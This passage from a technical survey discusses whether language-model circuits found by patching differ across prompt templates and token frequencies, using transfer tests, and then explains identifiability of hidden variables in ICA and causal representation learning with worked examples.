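They also tested whether sparse training would make a model use one circuit for all templates. Gao and colleagues had trained models of computer code in which most weights are zero, and these models have smaller circuits than ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues wrote prompts in which the model must close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, or tell "else" from "elif", using many code patterns for each task. They kept about 5.2% of the edges in each circuit and measured the average overlap between circuits from different patterns:

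| Model | Quotation marks | "else" or "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 0.369 | 0.393 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million nonzero weights | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million nonzero weights | 0.342 | 0.450 |

The model with 3.7 million nonzero weights, out of 110 million, is the closest match to the dense model in test loss, and its circuits overlap no more than the dense model's. Among the sparse models in the table, overlap rises as the number of nonzero weights falls. But the overlap between circuits for the two different tasks rises about as much, so the sparser models may be reusing the same few components for everything. All of these overlaps are far above the chance level of about 0.027. The code patterns share a good part of their circuits, unlike the two groups of agreement prompts.

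Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because a task can be worded in unlimited ways and researchers can test only some of them. They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. Their conclusion about comprehensive circuits goes beyond the evidence from overlap, which does not show whether one prompt's circuit would also work on another.

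One comparison of circuits across wordings used a single pair of prompts, "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent". The two circuits had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.126. The score is the probability of verbs with the correct grammatical number minus the probability of verbs with the incorrect one.

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
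|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch…" | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

Wu and colleagues stress the last figure and say that the senators' circuit pushes the model in the wrong direction. But every edge outside the circuit carries activations from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which requires the other form of the verb. A circuit that restored nothing would therefore also give a negative score, unless the model fails on the corrupted prompt. The result shows that the senators' circuit does not work on the other prompt, but it may not show that the circuit pushes the model the wrong way. The circuit from "The teachers the parent" does keep most of the score on the senators prompt, although the two circuits share only about an eighth of their combined edges.

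### Prompt families without a corrupted input

All of these circuits depend on a corrupted prompt, so a difference between two templates could come from the corruption as well as the model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, 2026) avoids this problem with ACC++, a method that extracts a circuit from a single run of the model without patching. ACC++ looks for the components that cause each attention head to attend where it does, and the low-dimensional signals they send to the head.

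On IOI, the circuits for individual prompts form well-defined clusters. The heads receive systematically different signals in different clusters, which Franco interprets as distinct mechanisms for identifying the indirect object's name. Similarly, across languages, the model reuses its components, but many of the signals are specific to one language. In a case study of four languages, related languages had more similar circuits.

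This is good evidence that the dependence on prompts is not just a side effect of choosing corrupted inputs. It also reveals a difference that a list of edges can't show, since the same head can play the same role in two prompts while responding to different signals. For example, two circuits could contain the same name mover, but it might attend to "Mary" because of a signal about position in one template and a signal about the name itself in the other.

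### Running one wording's circuit on another

The direct way to test whether a model uses the same mechanism for two wordings is to find a circuit on one and run it on the other. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) did this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* with 32 variants of four tasks. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, leaving out tasks that a model could not do. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges.

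Their IOI variants are useful because nearly all of them share one corruption rule, which replaces the second mention of the subject with a random name. The clean prompts differ in the order of the names, in whether the giving is active or passive, and in whether the people are called "Mary" and "John" or "Person X" and "Person Y". One variant adds a distracting clause, such as "Mary was talking on the phone". Another has three people, and its corruption replaces two names, so the corruption changes along with the wording.

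Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants that differ in only one respect, across all tasks and models. They counted a transfer from variant *i* to variant *j* as a failure if *i*'s circuit was less faithful than *j*'s own circuit on *j*'s test prompts, by more than the noise they estimated from resampling those prompts.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
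|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In entity binding, the model must recall, for example, which object is in box E after reading a list of objects and boxes. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first of eight objects had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The questions differ only in the letter of the box, so a change that looks trivial to a reader can affect the circuit considerably.

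Rai and colleagues consider the seven pairs that transfer in neither direction their strongest evidence for different mechanisms. Four of the seven are IOI pairs, including at least one in each model. This supports template-specific mechanisms less strongly than the low overlaps suggest, because 14 of the 21 IOI pairs transfer in one direction, which may mean that one variant's mechanism includes the other's. Some of the failures in GPT-2 small may also occur because the model answers only 61% of the three-person prompts and 68% of the prompts with a distracting clause correctly, which makes its circuits for those prompts a poor standard for comparison.

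The overlap between two circuits poorly predicts whether one will work in place of the other. The median Jaccard index is 0.54 for pairs that transfer in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transfer in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that transfer in neither.

In a separate experiment, Rai and colleagues showed that a single circuit can hide two mechanisms. They mixed arithmetic and entity-binding prompts in equal numbers and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as good as the circuits found on each task alone (0.92 and 0.60). But the arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 15% were shared with only the arithmetic circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit, and 28% with both. Pooling several templates for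 one task could hide a difference between them in the same way, and the faithfulness score would not reveal it.

One proposal is to cluster prompts with similar edge scores before searching for circuits. In the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction, clustering separated the two variants almost perfectly. For most other pairs, it did no better than a random split.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

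Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that different circuits often do not indicate different mechanisms. They kept the prompt's structure fixed and varied only how common its tokens are in the training data.

Their task is literal copying. A prompt contains five random tokens, a target token, ten more random tokens, and then the first five tokens again. The model has to predict the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated five tokens with other random tokens of similar frequency, which removes the repetition. They divided common whole-word tokens into four frequency bands, matched the bands for word length, and added a control that draws tokens from all four bands in proportion to their frequency.

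They used ACDC, a search that patches activations directly instead of estimating effects from gradients. It goes through the edges, replaces each one's activation with the corrupted one, and deletes the edge if the model's output distribution hardly changes. They ran it on five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, under five conditions with three separate samples each, and obtained 75 circuits.

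Token frequency affected which edges the search kept. In every model, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, but even the overlap within a band was low in the larger models. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the overlap index was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Only 15.4% of all the edges that appeared in this model's circuits were common to all five conditions, which would suggest strong specialisation if edge counts were the only evidence.

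Bayat Makou and colleagues then ran each circuit on prompts from the other bands. On average, a circuit's accuracy was only 0.02 to 0.03 higher on its own band than on the others. Circuits from different samples of the same band also performed about as well on each other's prompts as on their own, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. In the largest model, though, only 21% to 27% of the edges recurred in all three searches.

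The average includes one weaker result, from the largest model. Its circuits found on rarer tokens reached 92.1% accuracy on more common tokens, but those found on more common tokens reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rarer tokens being larger and containing more of the other circuits' edges. The drop to 71.7% is large enough that "interchangeable" describes the circuits in the smaller models better than those in this one.

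The edges common to all five conditions kept only part of the full circuit's accuracy, from 71% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions did much better, and in models above 70 million parameters they closed at least 99% of the remaining gap to the full circuit's accuracy. This shared core contains previous token heads and induction heads, which are known to copy repeated sequences, more often than chance would predict.

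Another of their measurements is less convincing. They added the edges specific to one band to the common core and compared the accuracy gain on that band with the gain on the others. In the largest model the gains were 0.756 and 0.733, a ratio of 97%, and the smallest model had the lowest ratio, 81%. But in every model the gain on the same band equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, while elsewhere Bayat Makou and colleagues report that edges found in only one band add almost nothing. The added edges may therefore include some that several bands share, and it would be unsurprising if those helped every band. The runs of whole circuits on other bands don't have this problem.

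### Swapping states and separating two known rules

Two circuits might give the same answers while representing the information differently. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues used an interchange test, which is activation patching between two clean prompts. They took the residual stream at the last token of a prompt from one band and put it into a run on a prompt from another. If the two bands use the same internal format, the model should output the target of the first prompt. Models above 70 million parameters did so at least 94% of the time when patched at their best layer. Swaps between bands worked about as well as swaps within a band, differing by at most 0.004.

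The interchange test shows that the bands share a format for the result, but it gives little evidence that they share the steps that lead to it. The best layers were late, the last of 12 in one model and the last of 24 in another. By then the residual stream at the last token should largely encode the answer itself, as it did near the end of the prompt in the multiple-choice experiments of Wong and colleagues. Copying it would therefore transfer the answer regardless of how the model had computed it.

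Their control experiment provides better support. A transfer test that never failed would be useless, so they built a task known to involve two mechanisms. The prompt begins with a cue token. Under one cue, the model must find an earlier occurrence of the query token and copy the token after it. Under the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a fixed table memorised in training.

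They trained ten small transformers, and seven learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, they removed groups of components and checked the effect on each rule. In six models, removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not recall, while removing the MLP layers after the first damaged recall but not copying. So these six models had separate routes for copying and recall.

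The same search and transfer test then gave a very different result from the one for token frequency:

| Comparison in the two-rule models | Result |
|---|---|
| Overlap of circuits for the same rule | 0.789 |
| Overlap of circuits for different rules | 0.211 |
| Overlap expected from circuit size alone | 0.141 |
| Accuracy on new samples of the same rule, relative to the original sample | 0.999 |
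| Gain from one rule's extra edges on the other rule, relative to the gain on its own | −0.056 |

In the last row, the extra edges for one rule did not help the other at all, whereas the corresponding ratio in the frequency experiments was between 0.81 and 0.97. The test can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are as distinct as copying and recall. Two templates for IOI probably differ less than that, and the control does not show how small a difference the test can detect.

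### What has to stay corrupted

The result of a transfer test also depends on which activations the edges outside the circuit carry. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish edge-level evaluation, where only the selected edges carry clean activations and all others carry corrupted ones, from source-level evaluation. In source-level evaluation, a component with at least one selected edge sends its clean activation to all later components. For example, if a circuit includes only the edge from head 5.5 to head 8.6, source-level evaluation also sends 5.5's clean activation to every other later head.

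The common core had an accuracy between 0.12 and 0.62 at the edge level and between 0.51 and 0.99 at the source level. In the largest model, accuracy was 0.85 higher under the more permissive source-level evaluation. A circuit could therefore pass a source-level transfer test through connections that the search had rejected, so the edge-level test is more trustworthy.

The values given to the remaining edges also affect the result. When these values came from the usual corrupted prompts, edges from the same band had a small but statistically significant accuracy advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 in all five models. When Bayat Makou and colleagues set the other edges to zero instead, the advantage shrank to at most 0.012, and they suggest that the corruption procedure had produced it. But zeroing also reduced the larger models' accuracy to almost nothing, which left little room for any advantage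 to appear. The test with corrupted prompts may therefore be more informative, despite its small bias.

They repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, using nouns of different frequencies, and again found that the circuits had different edges but transferred broadly. Only one model showed a significant advantage (0.019) for circuits tested on their own frequency band. The finding that rarer tokens have larger circuits did not replicate, and the asymmetry between rare and common tokens reversed in four of the five models. They did not repeat the interchange or source-level tests on this task.

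Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They studied one family of models, two tasks and one kind of variation. ACDC kept or removed each edge for all token positions at once, so the transfer test would miss cases where two bands use the same edge at different positions. It would also miss differences between features inside a component, and it could reliably detect only advantages above a threshold that ranged from 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. They ran only three searches per condition, which is few, especially for the largest models, for which they recommend at least five.

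### Which studies have tested for transfer

To show that two wordings use different mechanisms, a researcher should find a circuit on each and run both circuits on the prompts of each wording, with everything outside the circuit corrupted. The researcher should then compare any loss in performance with the loss between repeated searches on the same wording. If neither circuit works on the other wording, each lacks something the other wording needs. If both work, the edges that differ between them don't matter for the behaviour, however few edges they share.

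By this standard, the evidence for template-specific mechanisms is uneven. Wu and colleagues report the most striking overlaps, but they tested transfer on only one pair of prompts, and one of the two circuits largely worked on the other prompt. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Franco did not run a transfer test either. Rai and colleagues ran it systematically, with a noise estimate, and found that about one pair in twenty fails in both directions. Their noise estimate covers the choice of test prompts but not repeated searches. They also fixed every circuit at 5% of the edges, so a circuit that contained the start of the right mechanism might still fail on a harder variant because it was too small.

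A circuit can transfer between templates even if the model uses different mechanisms on them. Rai and colleagues' mixed circuit worked on arithmetic and entity binding because it contained parts of both mechanisms, and a circuit from one template could transfer for the same reason if the model ran two mechanisms side by side on that template. A transfer test would also miss the different signals that Franco found, because it keeps or removes an edge without examining what passes along it. Shared edges are therefore good evidence that the model uses the same route through the network, but weaker evidence that it computes the same thing along that route.

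The frequency study does not contradict the template studies, because changing a token's frequency leaves all the information in the same positions, while changing a template usually moves it. The agreement prompts of Bayat Makou and colleagues all have one form, a subject followed by a noun of the opposite number. The missing experiment is a transfer test between the two groups of agreement templates that Wu and colleagues found, with repeated searches within each group.

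## Why hidden variables cannot be recovered from one distribution

Two circuits can share few connections and still produce the same behaviour, so the behaviour alone does not determine which connections a search will return. Statisticians met a similar problem decades ago when inferring hidden quantities from measurements. Many different sets of hidden quantities can explain the same data equally well. More data of the same kind does not narrow the choice, but data from different conditions can, and the theorems in this field state how different the conditions must be.

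### Latent variables and mixing functions

A latent variable is a hidden quantity that nobody observes directly but that determines what they do observe. Suppose three people are talking in a room with three microphones, and each microphone records a mixture of the voices. The voices are the latent variables *z* = (*z*₁, *z*₂, *z*₃), the recordings are the observed variables *x*, and the room acts as a mixing function *f*:

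$$x = f(z)$$

The researcher observes only *x*. The theory usually assumes that *f* is invertible, so the recordings still contain all the information about the voices, but the researcher cannot simply invert *f* without knowing it.

Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover *z* by assuming that the latents are statistically independent. Causal representation learning instead allows some latents to cause others. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability researchers should apply causal representation learning to language models, treating a layer's activations as the observed data and concepts such as sentiment or topic as the latents.

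*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) calls a model identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different distributions of observations. One of its counterexamples is a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same coin as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4 (about 69% heads). After a billion tosses, an observer can estimate the ratio precisely, but no estimation method can tell the two settings apart, because both produce the same distribution of tosses.

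In ICA, some ambiguity is harmless. The recordings don't determine the order of the latents, and doubling a latent while halving its weight in every recording leaves *x* unchanged. Researchers therefore aim to identify the latents up to order and scale.

### Three Gaussian latents and a rotation

Let the mixing be linear, *x* = *Az*, where *A* is an invertible 3 × 3 matrix and the latents *z* are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean and covariance completely determine a Gaussian distribution, so everything the researcher can learn from *x* is in its covariance matrix, *AA*ᵀ.

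Now take any rotation *R* and define rival latents *z*′ = *Rz* with a rival mixing matrix *A*′ = *AR*ᵀ. Since *R*ᵀ*R* is the identity, *A*′*z*′ = *AR*ᵀ*Rz* = *Az*, and the rival model produces exactly the same observations. The rival latents are also independent Gaussians with variance 1. For a rotation of 45 degrees (combined with a harmless change of sign), they are

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad z_3' = z_3$$

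*z*₁′ and *z*₂′ each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent because they are jointly Gaussian. A researcher who settled on them would have two independent variables, each an equal mix of two real ones.

Rotating the latents by any other angle about any other axis would fit the data equally well, because the latents form a round cloud that looks the same from every side. So none of the three latents can be identified from the data. The covariance matrix of three observed variables has six distinct entries and *A* has nine, which leaves three numbers undetermined, corresponding to the three angles that specify a rotation.

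Among independent latents, only Gaussians can have a joint distribution that looks the same after any rotation. Three independent uniform latents, for example, fill a cube, and a rotated cube looks different. With linear mixing, one distribution is therefore enough to identify the latents if at most one of them is Gaussian. With nonlinear mixing, one distribution is not enough even if none of them are Gaussian.

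### A second environment

An environment is a set of data drawn under one condition. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) defines it as a mixing function shared by all environments, paired with a distribution of the latents that varies between them.

Suppose that in a second environment the three latents have variances 4, 9 and 1 instead of 1, 1 and 1. With *D* for the diagonal matrix of the new variances, the covariance of *x* is Σ₀ = *AA*ᵀ in the first environment and Σ₁ = *ADA*ᵀ in the second. The researcher can estimate both matrices from the data and combine them:

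$$\Sigma_1 \Sigma_0^{-1} = A D A^{\top} (A A^{\top})^{-1} = A D A^{-1}$$

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the stretching factor. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the columns of *A*, and the eigenvalues are 4, 9 and 1. When the eigenvalues all differ, each eigenvector is unique up to scale, so the researcher can recover *A* up to the order and scale of its columns and use it to recover the latents.

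The second environment also exposes the 45-degree rival. The covariance of *z*₁′ and *z*₂′ is half the difference between the variances of *z*₁ and *z*₂, which is now (4 − 9)/2 = −2.5, so the rivals are no longer independent. Other variances in the second environment would give the researcher less:

| Variances in the second environment | Latents identified | Covariance of the 45-degree blends of *z*₁ and *z*₂ | Covariance of the 45-degree blends of *z*₂ and *z*₃ |
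|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 9, 1) | all three | −2.5 | 4 |
| (4, 1, 1) | *z*₁ only | 1.5 | 0 |
| (4, 4, 4) | none | 0 | 0 |

With (4, 1, 1), the eigenvalue 1 occurs twice. Every direction in the plane of the second and third columns of *A* is then an eigenvector, and any rotation within that plane fits both environments. The researcher can recover *z*₁ but knows *z*₂ and *z*₃ only as a pair. A third environment with variances (1, 4, 1) would separate them. With (4, 4, 4), *ADA*⁻¹ is four times the identity matrix, so every direction is an eigenvector and the researcher learns nothing about the axes. With (4, 9, 1), the researcher can recover *z*₃ even though its variance does not change, because the variances of the other two latents do.

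Bi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Is a Riesz Energy*, turn this into a measure of how hard two Gaussian latents are to tell apart. Let *p*ᵢ(*k*) be the variance of latent *i* in environment *k*, rescaled so that each latent's average over the *K* environments is 1. Then

$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\left(p_i(k) - p_j(k)\right)^2}{p_i(k)\, p_j(k)}$$

is the information that each sample carries, on average, about a rotation mixing latents *i* and *j*. It is zero exactly when the two rescaled variance profiles coincide. For large samples, the expected squared error in the direction of latent *j* is about *E*ⱼ/*n*, where *n* is the number of samples and *E*ⱼ is the sum of 1/*S*ᵢⱼ over the other latents.

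In the (4, 9, 1) example, *S* is 0.26 for *z*₁ and *z*₂, 0.56 for *z*₁ and *z*₃, and 1.78 for *z*₂ and *z*₃. This gives *E* values of 5.7 for *z*₁, 4.5 for *z*₂ and 2.3 for *z*₃. Therefore *z*₃, whose variance never changed, is the easiest to recover accurately, and *z*₁ is the hardest because its profile is close to that of *z*₂.

Two environments can in principle identify any number of Gaussian latents under linear mixing, provided that all the profiles differ. But the profiles of *d* latents are then *d* points on a line, and neighbouring points get closer as *d* grows. Bi and colleagues show that even with evenly spread profiles, *E* grows in proportion to *d*² for two environments, *d* log *d* for three, and *d* for any fixed number of four or more. Adding environments helps only if they change the variances in new ways. If eight environments produce profiles that all lie on one line,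 *E* grows as fast as it does with two.

### When the mixing is nonlinear

Allowing *f* to be any smooth invertible function makes the problem much worse, and non-Gaussian latents no longer rescue it. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) says that identifiability then "has to be bought back with extra structure". The reason is a construction that Darmois published in 1952. For any two observed variables, define

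$$g(\xi_1, \xi_2) = P(x_2 < \xi_2 \mid x_1 = \xi_1)$$

which is the rank of *x*₂ among all cases that have the same *x*₁. If *x*₁ is a person's height and *x*₂ their weight, *g* is the person's weight percentile among people of the same height. Tall and short people are equally likely to be in the 90th percentile for their own height, so the percentile is independent of height, although weight is not. Height and percentile together determine weight, so no information is lost.

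Height now counts as an independent component of the data under ICA. Starting the construction from weight instead makes weight an independent component, and we could equally well start from any smooth blend of the two. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) generalizes the construction by applying the same step to one variable after another until all of them are independent.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved the general impossibility result in 1999. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, restate it as follows: for a random vector with any distribution, there is a transformation *g* that makes its components independent standard Gaussians and changes the first component only by a monotonic rescaling. They then combine it with the rotation argument. Transform the true latents into Gaussians with *g*, rotate them by a matrix *M*,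 and transform them back:

$$z' = g^{-1}(M\, g(z))$$

The result has exactly the same distribution as *z* but blends its components nonlinearly. The researcher can change the mixing function *f* to compensate for the blend. So with only one distribution and an unrestricted *f*, no assumption about the latents' distribution can rule the blend out.

One solution is to restrict *f*. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) does this with a sparsity condition on how the latents enter the observations. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) derives a condition with the same algebraic form as the one below, but with image pixels in place of environments. The other solution is to leave *f* unrestricted and require more environments.

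### Seven environments for three latents

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, assume that the latents are independent within each environment *u*. The label *u* can be a time segment, a class label or anything else that the researcher observes alongside *x*. The log-density of the latents is then a sum with one term for each of the *n* latents:

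$$\log p(z \mid u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(z_i, u)$$

Write *q*ᵢ′ for the slope of *q*ᵢ at the point *z*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ″ for its curvature there. For three latents, these make a list of six numbers:

$$w(z, u) = (q_1', q_2', q_3', q_1'', q_2'', q_3'')$$

Their variability assumption requires that, for every point *z*, there are 2*n* + 1 environments *u*₀, …, *u*₂ₙ for which the 2*n* differences *w*(*z*, *u*ⱼ) − *w*(*z*, *u*₀) are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. With three latents, this takes six differences and therefore seven environments. Given infinite data, the researcher then recovers every latent up to order and an invertible, possibly nonlinear rescaling, such as taking a logarithm.

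The proof shows what the independence is for. Suppose that a researcher has found rival variables *y* that fit the data in every environment and are also independent within each. Each true latent is some function of the rivals, *z*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ(*y*), and the aim is to show that *v*ᵢ depends on only one of them. The rivals' log-density is also a sum of one-variable terms, so differentiating it with respect to two different rivals, *y*ₐ and *y*_b, gives zero apart from terms that are the same in every environment. Doing the same to the true latents' log-density and collecting those terms in *c*(*y*) gives

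$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ q_i'' \frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_a} \frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_b} + q_i' \frac{\partial^2 v_i}{\partial y_a \partial y_b} \right] = c(y)$$

Only the slopes and curvatures change between environments. Subtracting the equation for *u*₀ from each of the other six removes *c*(*y*), so the theorem requires one more environment than there are unknowns. This leaves six equations in six unknowns (three products of derivatives and three cross-derivatives), with zero on the right-hand side. If the six differences are linearly independent, all six unknowns must be zero. The product of ∂*v*ᵢ/∂*y*ₐ and ∂*v*ᵢ/∂*y*_b is then zero for every pair of rivals, so no true latent depends on two of them. If the differences are dependent, nonzero solutions remain and the proof does not rule out a blend.

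Khemakhem and colleagues reach a similar condition for latents whose distributions belong to an exponential family, a class that includes the Gaussian:

$$p(z_i \mid u) \propto Q_i(z_i) \exp\left[ \sum_{j=1}^{k} T_{ij}(z_i)\, \lambda_{ij}(u) \right]$$

The functions *Q*ᵢ and *T*ᵢⱼ stay fixed, and the environment sets the *k* parameters λᵢⱼ for each latent. For a Gaussian whose mean μ and variance *v* both change, *k* is 2, the functions *T* are *z* and *z*², and the parameters are μ/*v* and −1/(2*v*). The theorem requires *nk* + 1 environments for which the *nk* × *nk* matrix

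$$L = \left(\lambda(u_1) - \lambda(u_0), \; \ldots, \; \lambda(u_{nk}) - \lambda(u_0)\right)$$

is invertible. Its columns are again differences from a baseline environment, and they must again be linearly independent.

With three latents and *k* = 2, this also comes to seven environments. It comes to four with *k* = 1 and ten with *k* = 3, whereas Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner need seven for any *k* above 1. These counts are therefore enough for a proof, but a researcher might manage with fewer. Both counts grow in proportion to the number of latents, as is usual for general mixing functions. Recovering less can require far fewer environments. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* shows that two auxiliary environments are enough to find which variables cause which, without recovering the values of the latents.

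### The variance example under nonlinear mixing

The (4, 9, 1) example changes only variances, so *k* is 1 and each latent has a single parameter, −1/(2*v*). The second environment changes the three parameters by (0.375, 0.444, 0) relative to the baseline. This one change was enough for linear mixing, but here it gives only one of the three columns that *L* needs. Environments with variances (4, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 4) would give the other two, (0.375, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.375), and *L* would be invertible.

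If the researcher had used (1, 9, 1) instead of (1, 1, 4), the third column of *L* would be (0, 0.444, 0). This is the first column minus the second, so *L* would not be invertible, even though the number of environments is the same. The variance of *z*₃ would be the same in every environment. Under linear mixing, this helped to pick out *z*₃. Here it makes a row of *L* zero, so the theorem no longer guarantees recovery, though it doesn't rule it out.

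The assumption of variability fails when only the variances change, no matter how many environments there are. The log density of a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance *v* has slope −*z*/*v* and curvature −1/*v*, so the slope is *z* times the curvature. Each latent therefore contributes one independent direction instead of two, and the differences span at most three of the six dimensions. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner prove that their assumption cannot hold for any family with *k* = 1.

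They add that it also excludes Gaussians whose mean and variance both change, but this does not follow from their theorem. The theorem requires that the pairs of first and second derivatives of the functions *T* not all be proportional. For *z* and *z*², these pairs are (1, 0) and (2*z*, 2), which are not proportional. Khemakhem and colleagues' theorem also covers this case.

Khemakhem and colleagues also tested their method on simulated data, which they generated by passing five latents through a random neural network in 40 environments of 1,000 samples each. The recovered latents had an average correlation of more than 0.95 with the true ones, while three comparison methods that did not use the environment labels failed. The theorem requires only 11 environments for five latents, even when both means and variances change, so the simulation does not show how well the method works near that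 minimum.

### Changes that do not separate the latents

If two Gaussian latents with mean 0 have the same variance in every environment, two rows of *L* are identical and *L* is not invertible. Recovery is then impossible, because the 45-degree blends of the two latents are also independent in every environment, and adding more environments of the same kind does not help. *L* also fails to be invertible if the parameters of one latent always shift in proportion to those of another.

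Joshi and colleagues illustrate this for language models with a sparse shift autoencoder, which learns concepts from pairs of samples that differ in some concepts. If every natural change in sentiment comes with a change in topic, the method recovers quantities that reflect neither one separately. Such a result can still be useful, just as (4, 1, 1) still separates *z*₁ from the other two. *Continual Learning of Nonlinear Independent Representations* (2024) describes the nonlinear case, where a few distributions identify a group of latents only jointly and further distributions identify its members one by one.

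A researcher also cannot create environments by sorting a single dataset according to something computed from *x*, because the label must add information that *x* does not contain. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner illustrate this with the mixture *x*₁ = *z*₁ + *z*₂. If the value of *x*₁ serves as the label *u*, then *z*₁ = *u* − *z*₂ within each environment, so the two latents are completely dependent. This violates the assumption that they are independent given *u*.

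Even an invertible *L* is not always enough to recover the latents. Suppose three Gaussian latents have variance 1 in four environments, and only their means differ, being (0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). Then *k* is 1, the parameters are the means, and *L* is twice the identity matrix, so the environments satisfy the rank condition. But rotating the latents and their means together reproduces the data in all four. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that this ambiguity remains whenever the latents are Gaussian and only their means change.

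A researcher who also knew that each environment had moved exactly one latent could reject every rotation except those that reorder the axes or reverse their direction. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) notes that studies of causally linked latents commonly make a similar assumption, that the differences between environments come from interventions on the latents.

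## How many interventions each hidden variable needs

If each environment changes only one latent, a researcher can let some latents cause others instead of assuming they are independent. Theorems in causal representation learning give how many interventions are enough to identify the latents, and what ambiguity remains when the interventions are weaker.

### Causal links and kinds of intervention

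Researchers draw causal links between latents as arrows in a graph without loops. An arrow from *z*₂ to *z*₁ makes *z*₂ a parent of *z*₁. The ancestors of a latent are its parents, their parents and so on. Each latent has a mechanism, the rule that produces it from its parents and some random noise, such as *z*₁ = −*z*₂ + ε₁. An intervention replaces the mechanisms of one or more latents, its targets, and leaves the other mechanisms and the mixing function alone. It can take three forms:

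- A soft intervention changes the mechanism but may keep the dependence on the parents, as in *z*₁ = −0.5*z*₂ + ε₁.
- A hard intervention cuts the dependence on the parents but leaves the latent random, as in *z*₁ = ε₁′.
- A do-intervention sets the latent to a constant, as in *z*₁ = 1.

Usage varies. Some papers call hard interventions "perfect", and some reserve "hard" for do-interventions.

The table lists the main results for *d* latents. Most of them also need a baseline environment with no intervention, which the counts don't include.

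| Mixing | Latents | Interventions that are enough | Remaining ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | linear links | one hard per latent | order and scale |
| linear | any links | one soft per latent | order, scale, and a blend of each latent with its ancestors |
| nonlinear | linear links, Gaussian noise | one hard per latent | order and scale |
| nonlinear | any links, known graph and targets | one hard per latent | a rescaling of each latent |
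| nonlinear | independent, known targets | one on every latent except one | a rescaling of each latent |
| nonlinear | any links, unknown graph | two hard per latent | order and a rescaling of each latent |
| linear | any links | 2⌈log₂ *d*⌉ do-interventions, each on several latents | order and scale |
| linear | any links, additive noise | *d* hard, on linearly independent sets of latents | order and scale |
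| linear | linear links | on the order of log *d*, each setting several latents to zero | order and scale |
| polynomial | additive noise | many soft ones on random pairs | everything except the split between latents that are never targets and the rest |

### Two latents and a missing intervention

The first row comes from *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022), which proves that one hard intervention on each latent, plus the baseline, is sufficient, and that fewer interventions are not enough in the worst case. An earlier result by Liu and colleagues required twice as many interventions and a graph with no more links than latents.

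Their smallest example shows what goes wrong with fewer. Two latents follow *z*₂ = ε₂ and *z*₁ = −*z*₂ + ε₁, where both noises have variance 1, and the researcher observes

$$x_1 = -2z_1 + 2z_2 \qquad x_2 = 2z_1 - z_2$$

There are two environments, the baseline and one in which an intervention lowers the variance of *z*₂ from 1 to 1/4. Now consider the rival latents *z*₁′ = *z*₁ + *z*₂ and *z*₂′ = *z*₂, with the mixing

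$$x_1 = -2z_1' + 4z_2' \qquad x_2 = 2z_1' - 3z_2'$$

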